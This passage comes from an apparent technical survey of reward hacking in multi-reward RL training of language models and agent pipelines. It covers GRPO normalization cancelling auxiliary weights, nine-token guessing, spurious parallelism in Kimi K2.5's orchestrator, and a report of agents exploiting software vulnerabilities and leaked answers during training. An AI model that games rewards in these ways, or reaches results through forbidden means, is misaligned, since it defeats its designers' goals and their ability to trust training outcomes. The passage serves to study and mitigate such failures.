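Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the combined reward is the average of the two:

| Outcome | Combined reward | Shortcut | Serious attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 0.5 | 90% | 0% |
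| Task reward only | 0.5 | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| Average reward | | 0.55 | 0.505 |

The shortcut's lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045

where f(1,0) is the combined reward for task success alone and f(0,0) is the reward for neither. The serious attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut 10%, but the shortcut earns more on average because it never comes away with nothing.

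The theorem covers every symmetric rule, one that treats the two rewards interchangeably and gives more for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof uses only the average update and does not account for the randomness of sampling.

Correctness may not decline until late in training. In a simulation with the numbers above, the policy started with a 45% chance of a serious attempt and a 5% chance of the shortcut. Serious attempts became more common at first, so an early check would have shown correctness improving. The shortcut then replaced them, and its probability reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

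GRPO is optimizing the reward correctly when it favours the shortcut here, because the shortcut has the higher average reward. An exact policy gradient, which follows the average reward directly, also favours it. Favouring the shortcut isn't always reward hacking, either. If the designer's true values for the task and the auxiliary goal are w_P and w_A, the serious attempt is better only when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. A designer who values correctness at 0.6 and brevity at 0.4 should prefer the shortcut on a question where ρ is 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3, which is less than 0.4.

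The obvious fix for a designer who cares mostly about correctness is to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight. In the example, weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward lower the shortcut's average reward to 0.19 and raise the serious attempt's to 0.83.

### Why a small weight may not help

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the weight. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, none correct and one short, and the bonus for a short answer is b. The mean reward is b/8 and the standard deviation is b√7/8, so the short answer's advantage is

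(b − b/8) / (b√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The bonus b cancels:

| | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| Standard deviation | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Advantage of the short answer | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of each long answer | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If all eight answers were long and only one was correct, the correct one would also get +2.65. So when the model can't solve a question, training reinforces a short wrong answer as strongly as it reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question.

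The weight does matter in groups that contain both kinds of success. Suppose one of the eight answers is correct but long, another is short but wrong, and the other six are long and wrong. With equal weights, the first two each get +1.73. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct answer gets +2.63 and the short one gets −0.08. A small weight on brevity therefore works on questions the model sometimes gets right, but not on questions where every answer in the group is wrong.

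A penalty for long answers has the same effect as a bonus for short ones. The two differ only by a constant, which GRPO removes, so the short answer again gets an advantage of +2.65. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that adding any constant to a correctness reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* also calculates how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the task weight, before training settles on the shortcut. These figures assume that no response can earn both rewards:

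| Success rate of a serious attempt (ρ) | Exact policy gradient | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

On easier questions, the auxiliary weight can be larger under GRPO than the average rewards suggest. On the hardest questions in the table, even a weight of 0.001 is too large if the model already prefers the shortcut. Training sets usually mix easy and hard questions, so the analysis gives no single weight that is safe for all of them. However, the analysis treats each question separately, whereas a language model that learns to make serious attempts on easier questions may also do so on harder ones.

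Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same cancellation in single agents that act over many steps. The main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which a run earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, and its reward included the change in its prediction score from one step to the next, weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. In groups where every run failed, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 at all three weights. They can exceed 2.65 because the program compared up to 200 steps at once. All three agents ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly and used all 50 steps without finishing the task.

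Wang then removed only the division by the standard deviation, and success rose from 1.0% to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of ordinary training with no prediction reward. An agent with neither the prediction reward nor the division reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward did not improve success. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, but a difference of 50 points is too large to be due to chance.

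Rewarding the change in a prediction score resembles potential-based shaping, but shaping's guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. Wang also points out that even if the auxiliary reward adds up to little over the run, training can still favour it over the task when GRPO rescales the individual steps.

The same amplification happens when every answer in a group is correct. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks slightly with each reasoning token. Dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in length into full-sized advantages, so training shortens easy answers instead of teaching the model to solve harder problems. The remedy was again to remove this division.

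### What happened to maths answers

*Multi-Reward Hacking* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The auxiliary reward was 1 for an answer under 200 tokens and 0 otherwise. Its main measure was pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

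| Reward in training | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: tokens | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Plain average of both | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Lagrangian version | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Plain average, no division by the standard deviation | 0.174 | 29 | 0.212 | 9 |

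Nine tokens is enough for the word "Answer" and a number. The 4-billion-parameter model guessed right about 21% of the time on a single attempt, and three more attempts barely raised that rate, which suggests that it mostly repeated the same guess.

The setup made correct answers rare at the start of training. The untrained models' answers averaged nearly 500 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved only 7.6% of the test problems in four attempts. If the training problems were similarly hard, at least 85% of its groups of eight would have contained no correct answer, and the weight cancels in such groups.

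The Lagrangian version adjusted the weight on brevity to keep at least half of the answers short. Once most answers were short, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the answers stayed at nine tokens. By then the model had probably stopped writing worked solutions, so GRPO had none to compare with the guesses. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't solve the problem either, since the model still ended up guessing with a coefficient of 0.01 and learned almost nothing with a coefficient of 1.

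Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem for Wang's agents but not for these models. This is probably because the maths test weighted the two rewards equally, so the shortcut could still have the higher average reward. None of the experiments tried a small weight on the auxiliary reward without that division, but the table of thresholds suggests that this could work on all but the hardest questions.

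### Programs, larger models and milder cases

The second auxiliary reward for maths was a deliberately absurd bonus for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. In the smaller Qwen model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made almost all answers negative, and 2–3% of single attempts were correct, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. But in the 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward worked. Its pass@4 was 0.616, against 0.634 for correctness alone, and only 4% of its answers were negative. Leaving the auxiliary reward out of a random half of the groups also worked for that model. Both methods failed on the brevity reward, so a weight that is safe for one model and auxiliary reward may not be safe for others.

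For the program-speed tests, the researchers chose coding problems whose reference solutions need at least 10 milliseconds on a large input. One auxiliary reward was for finishing within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do, and the other was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed.

| Reward in training | 1.7B: under 60 ms | 1.7B: under 3 ms | 4B: under 60 ms | 4B: under 3 ms |
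|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Plain average of both | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |

These pass@4 scores come from only 185 test problems, but the drops are large. They are also stronger evidence than the brevity test, because the limit was 4,096 tokens and the combined reward left both models worse than before training. With the 3-millisecond reward, the models learned to write programs that exit immediately.

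Training a 30-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer bonus looked normal for most of the run. Then the model's single-attempt accuracy collapsed to 4%, compared with 71% when it was trained on correctness alone. The brevity reward did less damage, lowering that model's accuracy to 58%. Llama-3.1-8B was also more resilient when trained on a plain average of correctness and brevity. It learned to reason within the 128 tokens that earned the bonus, and its accuracy ended between 55% and 62%, compared with 77% for correctness alone.

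*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a less artificial auxiliary reward. A single model learned to edit videos, with an auxiliary reward for good intermediate behaviour. When this reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished result fell. The model ran out of steps in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% when training rewarded only the result.

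Other length rewards have done much less damage. LACONIC, the length-budget method described earlier, hardly lowered accuracy, perhaps because its budget left enough room for the reasoning steps.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Plain GRPO adds the rewards and then standardizes the total, so a reward that varies more has more influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara et al., 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence.

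Their remedy is to standardize each reward within the group before adding them:

A = Σ w_k × (r_k − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

MO-GRPO sets every weight w_k to 1, which makes both correlations in the example 0.71. The method helped in a test where single models translated English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After plain GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B sometimes avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate language model preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% after MO-GRPO.

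In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with adjustable weights, then rescale the advantages over the whole batch. They point out that plain GRPO also loses information. If one of two answers earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Standardizing each reward separately gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on single models. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on maths with an extra reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model scored 29.8% on AIME competition problems before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

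However, standardizing the rewards separately and weighting them equally doesn't prevent the shortcut from taking over. In a group with no correct answer and one short one, correctness contributes nothing and the short answer still gets +2.65. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the 4-billion-parameter model also produced nine-token answers when trained with MO-GRPO, with a pass@4 of 0.217.

A small weight keeps its effect in GDPO because the program applies it after dividing by the standard deviation. A weight of 0.1 reduces the short answer's advantage from 2.65 to 0.26 before the batch-wide rescaling. But when Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of over-long answers hardly changed at 0.5 and clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the model maximizing the easier reward first. In the smaller model's training, the length reward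 reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at the same time.

Wang tested a similar separation in ALFWorld. It prevented the collapse, but the success rate was 31.2%, well below the 49.5% reached without the prediction reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes four attempts from one project's training logs. None beat the simpler baseline, but one ran out of memory and another was unstable or crashed, so the logs are weak evidence against the method.

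Removing the division altogether is also risky. In a tool-calling test, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct calls, on a scale from −3 to 3, and for correct format, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model used the correct format 76% of the time when trained with plain GRPO, but never when trained without the division. The division may have taught the model the format by amplifying the format reward, although the same amplification harms a model when the auxiliary reward is for brevity.

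### Counting the auxiliary reward only after success

Gating means counting an auxiliary reward only when the main task has been done correctly. *Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes a version called trust-anchored gating:

R = R_task × (1 + λ R_aux) / (1 + λ)

Both rewards are 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the auxiliary part. With λ = 1, the only difference from the plain average is the score for a short wrong answer:

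| Answer | Plain average | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward is now zero and the group has no effect on training. Penalising long correct answers by 0.5, with no length penalty for wrong ones, gives the same scores, so gating works for penalties as well as bonuses.

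With the gated reward, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.581. Its answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than after training on correctness alone. Its pass@4 fell by about 5 points, and its single-attempt accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 50.3% to 43.8%. The smaller model's answers became 33% shorter, and its pass@4 fell from 0.481 to 0.453. With the two program-speed rewards, the larger model scored 0.595 and 0.585, about the same as the 0.593 for correctness alone.

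Giving long correct answers some reward is important. When the researchers also tried a rule that gave 1 for a correct short answer and 0 for everything else, the 4-billion-parameter model went back to nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.219, because a lucky guess earned the full reward while a worked solution over 200 tokens earned nothing.

Even with a gate, the side effects extend to wrong answers. After gated training, 39% of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong, although such answers received no reward. The model starts writing without information about whether its answer will be right, so the brevity it learned from correct answers also shortens wrong ones.

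Gated training provably settles on the serious attempt for any positive λ, but the proof assumes that the shortcut and the serious attempt earn both rewards equally often. Suppose a shortcut is correct 40% of the time and always short, while a careful method is correct 60% of the time and always long. With λ = 1, the shortcut earns 0.40 on average and the careful method earns 0.30. The careful method earns more only if λ is below 0.5. In practice, the smaller model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, and none of the runs collapsed into guessing.

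Standardization still amplifies the auxiliary part when every answer in a group is correct. If only one of eight correct answers is short, it gets a standardized reward of +2.65 whatever the value of λ.

The method also includes a way to choose which reward acts as the gate, or "anchor". The researchers train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how unlikely each copy's outputs would have been under the original model. They choose the reward whose copy has drifted least, because shortcuts such as bare guesses are usually outputs that the original model almost never wrote. This procedure selected correctness in every test. In the brevity test with the larger Qwen model, the copy trained on correctness drifted by 1.01 per token on their measure, and the copy trained on brevity drifted by 4.18.

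These trial runs require extra computation, and the researchers acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee a reward that matches the designer's goal. The method also assumes that exactly one reward deserves priority. In a question-answering pipeline, the designer already knows that the answer score comes first, so the trial runs are unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues found that gating, which gives the length reward only for correct answers, works well with separate standardization. With GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately, gating raised their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With plain GRPO, gating raised the score from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers went over the limit.

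### From single models to pipelines

All of these collapses happened in single models, and the auxiliary rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking* were synthetic, chosen to test the theory. MMOA-RAG, the pipeline with the cap on sub-questions, also uses PPO with a learned baseline instead of GRPO. If the critic predicts a reward of 0 and the answer scores 0, a penalty of 0.5 gives an advantage of about −0.5, and a penalty of 0.01 gives about −0.01. The penalty's effect on the advantage therefore stays proportional to its weight, unless the program rescales the advantages later.

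The problem with average rewards can affect any algorithm, but it would probably do little harm in MMOA-RAG. The rewriter can most easily stay within the cap by writing a single sub-question every time, and the pipeline's F1 was only slightly lower even with no rewriter at all. By contrast, a maths model that stops working through problems loses most of its accuracy.

Pipelines trained with GRPO are more likely to favour the auxiliary reward over the task. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares systems, including some that standardize a shared reward within groups and add either a reward for each role or a penalty for invalid actions. Suppose a rewriter produces eight rewrites of one question, every final answer has an F1 of 0, and one rewrite exceeds the cap. After standardization, that rewrite gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.01. Partial credit makes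 this less common, because differences in F1 also add variation to the group's rewards. A designer could check for this by training with penalties of 0.5 and 0.05 and comparing how often the rewriter exceeds the cap.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) shows that standardizing all components' rewards with one mean and standard deviation can make updates unstable when one component's rewards differ greatly from the rest. A penalty on only one component can create such a difference. Standardizing each component's rewards separately removes this source of instability, but it can still turn a small penalty into a full-sized advantage.

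A penalty improved the answers in one pipeline. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* compares MMOA-RAG with the pipeline described earlier that subtracts an estimated hallucination risk from its shared reward. With Qwen3-8B, the pipeline with the penalty had an average F1 of 48.99 over three datasets, against 47.70 for MMOA-RAG. On RAGTruth, one of the three datasets, the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 31.98% to 21.24%. Removing the penalty from this pipeline lowered its average F1 by 2.59 points.

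That pipeline's advantage is the reward minus a moving average of recent rewards, usually standardized over a whole batch. When every answer to a question fails, the advantages are therefore scaled by a standard deviation that also includes questions the pipeline answers well, so a small penalty stays small. The researchers also tuned the weights on separate development questions. Either choice may have kept training from favouring the penalty over the task, but the experiments don't test them separately.

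## How components satisfy an auxiliary reward without doing the intended work

The maths models that converged on nine-token answers earned their brevity reward by skipping the reasoning. A component in a pipeline can likewise avoid a penalty by dropping useful work. It can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, or leave resource-intensive work to another component.

### Ways round the cap on sub-questions

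MMOA-RAG's cap of four sub-questions allows all of these. The examples below are possibilities, since Chen and colleagues don't report whether any of them happened. For the earlier question about which of six little-known composers lived longest, the best rewrite has one sub-question per composer.

The rewriter could join the sub-questions in pairs, so that each line covers the dates of two composers. A program that counts lines would count three sub-questions and record no penalty. If the retriever searches once per line, the pipeline saves three searches, but each query mixes two people and may fetch passages about only one. If another part of the program splits the lines at question marks before searching, the pipeline runs all six searches and the cap has no effect.

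The rewriter could also ask about only four of the six composers. This obeys the cap in every sense but makes the pipeline's answer worse. As the earlier figures for this question showed, the shorter rewrite can still earn a higher reward once the penalty is applied.

The rewriter can also produce a single vague sub-question, such as "lives of the six composers". The selector then has to sort through ten loosely related passages, and the generator has to work out the dates or rely on stored knowledge. If the generator still answers correctly, F1 stays high and so does the rewriter's reward. The generator may need a longer answer, but its length penalty doesn't affect the rewriter's reward. The lazy reasoning agent in ReMA similarly left its work to the planner.

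A more careful count would catch the joined lines, but restoring the missing composers would take a smaller penalty or a higher cap. A vague rewrite can satisfy any cap, so the designer would have to penalize the rewriter for the work its rewrites cause later in the pipeline.

### The parallel agents of Kimi K2.5

The main documented case with language models comes from *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI. The team trained an orchestrator, a model that splits a task into subtasks and assigns them to sub-agents that work in parallel. The orchestrator has one tool for creating a sub-agent with its own instructions and another for assigning it a task. Each sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes.

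Training updates only the orchestrator, so this is reinforcement learning on one model that directs others rather than joint training of a pipeline. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their messages as observations, much as MMOA-RAG treats search results. The developers froze the sub-agents partly to avoid the credit-assignment problem that comes with a shared reward.

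The developers say the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which they call serial collapse. They consider this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the behaviour make it worse even though a very different behaviour would be better. They don't explain in their report why it occurs, but one likely reason is that delegating lowers the score until a model has learned to delegate well. When Zarov and colleagues put two models that hadn't received their team training into Avalon-M1's organisation, both scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than they did alone.

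To encourage delegation, the Kimi developers added a bonus for creating sub-agents. An orchestrator can earn this bonus by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which the developers call spurious parallelism and class as reward hacking. They added a bonus for finished subtasks to prevent it. The full reward is

r = λ1 × r_parallel + λ2 × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel is the creation bonus, and r_finish is the completion bonus, which the report calls the "sub-agent finish rate". The weights λ1 and λ2 shrink to zero over training.

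The report doesn't give the weights or exact formulas for the bonuses, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the orchestrator can create up to ten sub-agents. The creation bonus is 0.2 times the share of those ten that it creates, and the completion bonus is 0.3 times the share of its sub-agents that finish. Early in training, the orchestrator is right 60% of the time when it does the work itself and 50% when it delegates.

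| Orchestrator's behaviour | No bonuses | Creation bonus only | Both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gives three sub-agents real subtasks, 90% of which they finish | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Creates ten sub-agents with impossible tasks, then does the work itself | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without bonuses, delegating earns less than working alone. The creation bonus makes creating the ten useless sub-agents the best choice, and adding the completion bonus makes real delegation slightly better. If practice later raises the accuracy of delegated work to 75%, delegation earns more than working alone even after both bonuses are removed.

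Kimi's training subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so reducing the bonuses' weights weakens their effect. Under standard GRPO, which does divide by it, even a tiny bonus could have kept its full effect in groups where every answer failed.

However, reducing the bonus's weight to zero only stops rewarding useless sub-agents; it doesn't penalize them. If they neither help nor hurt the final answer, nothing in the reward discourages the orchestrator from creating them. It could keep doing so after the bonus is gone, just as the nine-token answers persisted after the weight on brevity fell to zero.

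### Critical steps

The developers also limit training and evaluation runs by critical steps instead of total steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents. The measure counts only the slowest sub-agent in each group, because the others work at the same time:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

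Suppose the task is to look up the founding years of 24 universities and then write the answer. Each lookup takes one step, writing the answer takes one step, and starting a group of sub-agents takes one step.

| Plan | Steps by each sub-agent | Total steps | Critical steps | Total ÷ critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | – | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Three sub-agents, even split | 8, 8, 8 | 26 | 10 | 2.6 |
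| Three sub-agents, uneven split | 20, 2, 2 | 26 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Even split, plus three sub-agents that repeat the same searches | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 50 | 10 | 5.0 |

An even split reduces the critical steps from 25 to 10, while an uneven one reduces them only to 22. According to the launch announcement on the Kimi website, extra subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. But they don't add critical steps unless they take longer than the slowest useful subtask. The three duplicates nearly double the total work and add no critical steps, so an orchestrator could create them for the bonus without using more of its limit.

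The last column shows what *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls idealized speedup. The paper warns that redundant sub-agents inflate this measure, and here the duplicates raise it from 2.6 to 5.0 without finishing the task any sooner. Zhang's survey describes Kimi's creation bonus as a reward for genuine speedup over working alone, but Kimi calls it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that it simply rewards creating sub-agents.

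### What the Kimi results support

The trained team outscored a single agent on three benchmarks. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the team scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%, so much of the gap probably comes from the limit on how much text one agent can handle. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many items, the team's F1 was 79.0 and the single agent's was 72.7. On Moonshot's own benchmark for agent teams, the team scored 58.3 and the single agent 41.6.

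The team also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. The technical report gives this range for execution time, while the announcement gives it for the reduction in critical steps, so it is unclear how directly the developers timed the runs.

*Kimi K2.5* does not compare training with and without the bonuses, or give the schedule for reducing the weights or the share of runs that showed serial collapse or spurious parallelism. A chart shows accuracy and parallelism rising together during training. However, the developers also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, which alone would encourage delegation. In the BrowseComp test, the orchestrator had only 15 steps and each sub-agent had 100, so the orchestrator could hardly do the work alone.

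The evidence for the two failures is therefore the developers' own account, without published measurements. The account is believable because a bonus for creating sub-agents rewards creating them even if they are useless. It is much less certain that the completion bonus solved the problem.

### Trivial subtasks

The orchestrator can also exploit the completion bonus, because it writes the subtasks that the bonus counts. It could have ten sub-agents look up today's date and then do the real work itself. With the invented weights above, it would earn 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.10, compared with 0.83 for real delegation.

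The Kimi report doesn't explain what counts as finishing a subtask or how training checks it. If returning any message is enough, even a sub-agent with an impossible task can count as finished. A strict check against the assigned subtask would prevent this, but trivial subtasks would still pass. The bonus could also discourage useful work, since a difficult search that often fails lowers the finish rate. An orchestrator could keep its bonus high by delegating only the easy parts.

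Nothing in the report shows that either of these happened. Freezing the sub-agents also prevents them from learning to report unfinished tasks as finished, a risk that remains when a pipeline trains all its components together.

Counting activity in other ways leads to similar problems. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a parallelism reward for a single trained orchestrator that compares the number of calls in each round with a threshold, so a duplicate call counts as much as a useful one. Zhang lists a related failure, tool-spam, in which a model makes many redundant tool calls because successful calls earn a reward.

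Wu and colleagues train a main agent and its sub-agents together, with one language model in every role. They reward only the correctness of the final answer, not delegation or completion. A separate model then judges whether each sub-agent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful to the research. It receives the reference answer, the assigned subtask and the evidence the sub-agent found, but not the team's final answer.

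The judgement controls which advantages reach the sub-agent:

| Judgement | Team's advantage is +1 | Team's advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A favourable judgement can protect a sub-agent from blame but can't earn it anything extra. A correct report on a trivial subtask would probably count as neutral, and the main agent would gain nothing by having assigned it. A sub-agent could still escape blame with a report that the judge overrates. To limit the effect of such errors, the method treats any judgement made with less than 80% confidence as neutral. A separate scaling step stops teams with more sub-agents from receiving larger updates overall.

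On BrowseComp, this method scored 2.49 percentage points higher than joint training that gave every agent the same advantage, and it used 24.5% fewer critical steps. In this system, delegation became more efficient without a bonus for it. But the reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model that may already have delegated readily, so the result doesn't show that a model stuck in serial collapse could learn to delegate without a creation bonus.

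### DeepSeek's collaboration bonus

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a DeepSeek model, describes a bonus and a penalty that create opposing incentives. In the model's team mode, a lead agent creates teammates that work on the same code and message one another. The reward combines task performance, a collaboration bonus for delegation and communication, and a penalty for latency.

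The penalty uses an estimate called derived latency. The program represents a run as a graph of which events had to wait for which others. It gives each event a duration, calculated from its token count at a fixed processing speed plus measured tool time, and then finds the longest path through the graph. This resembles counting critical steps, except that longer replies count for more. Fixed speeds also make the estimate less sensitive to how busy the servers were.

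The latency penalty discourages pointless collaboration only when the collaboration delays the longest path. Two teammates could exchange unnecessary messages while a third finishes a longer job, and the team would collect the bonus with little or no added latency. The team could also reduce the penalty by giving up early on tasks it expected to fail. The report describes no test for either possibility. It also omits the size of the bonus, how training calculates it, and the results of training without it.

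The report compares teams with single agents under time limits. On 172 tasks from ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, teams reached a near-perfect score in 30.04% of attempts within eight hours, compared with 20.39% for single agents. After one hour, the figures were much closer, at 13.59% for teams and 12.79% for single agents. On FrontierSWE v2, another programming benchmark, teams scored 32.90% after 20 hours, and single agents scored 28.20%.

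DeepSeek's developers call these results preliminary. They compared the best team setups they had seen with the best single-agent setups available, which can exaggerate the difference if they tried more team setups than single-agent ones. The limits were also on time rather than tokens, so a team could do more work before the deadline. The results suggest that teams can be useful but don't separate the effect of the collaboration bonus from the effect of the extra work.

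The developers often saw agents attempt other kinds of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Some agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained leaked answers from the services that supply software packages. These cases don't involve the collaboration bonus, but they are a good reason to test whether agents can earn it without doing the intended work.

### Plotting the terms and reading the outputs

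The simplest check is to plot each part of the reward separately. Suppose that early in training a rewriter exceeds the cap on 40% of questions and the pipeline's average F1 is 0.55. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewriter's average reward is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. Later it never exceeds the cap, but F1 has fallen to 0.50, so its average reward is 0.50. A plot of the total reward would show an improvement even though the answers have become worse.

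Separate plots can also suggest how the rewriter is avoiding the penalty:

- If the number of lines falls but the words per line rise, the rewriter may be joining sub-questions.
- If F1 falls mainly on questions with many parts, it may be leaving out sub-questions that the generator needs.
- If the rewriter incurs fewer penalties while the selector and the generator incur more, it may be passing work on to them.

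None of these patterns is conclusive, so someone also has to read the outputs, and those near the threshold are the most informative. For the cap, a designer could look at questions that had five or six sub-questions before training and exactly four afterwards, and check what happened to the missing ones. If the rewriter removed repetition, the cap is working. If it merged sub-questions or dropped necessary ones, the rule needs to change. A large number of rewrites with exactly four sub-questions is a reason to check them, but useful trimming would produce the same number.

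### Measuring incentives before training

Plots and outputs reveal a problem only after the model has started to learn it. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) measure what a reward encourages before using it for training, then have a language model repair the reward. The agents they trained were small neural networks playing cooperative games, and the language model only designed the reward.

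Their clearest results come from Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two chefs prepare soup. In one layout, a counter separates the chefs. One can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pot, so they have to pass items across it. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, but the chefs can start cooking with fewer.

The game's built-in bonuses include 3 points for the chef who puts an ingredient into the pot and 5 for the chef who picks up a cooked soup, whether or not the soup is valid. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups. None was valid, and 386 contained a single onion. The chefs had learned to collect the pickup bonus without making the valid soups it was meant to encourage.

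To measure such an incentive, Urgun and Gungor return the game to a recorded moment and run one step twice. In one version a chef performs the action in question, and in the other both chefs stay still. The difference in that chef's reward shows whether the reward favors the action:

gap = reward for acting − reward for staying still

The gap should be negative for an invalid soup, but the built-in bonuses gave +5 for picking one up and 0 for starting to cook one. The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read these measurements, revised the reward's code and tested its revisions in training. The version to keep was then chosen by the score from the game itself.

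| Reward | Gap for cooking an invalid soup | Gap for picking one up | Game score | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid soups | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Smaller cooking penalty, with shared credit for adding ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| The same, with the pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
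| The same, with credit for the supplier when a chef collects a valid soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Each row comes from one training run, but the large differences are informative. Penalties alone stopped the chefs from making invalid soups, but the chefs didn't make valid ones either. The next version also rewarded both chefs when one of them added a useful ingredient, and the score rose to 110.7, even though the gap for picking up an invalid soup was still very slightly positive. The gaps can therefore show which part of a reward to examine, but they can't predict how well training will go.

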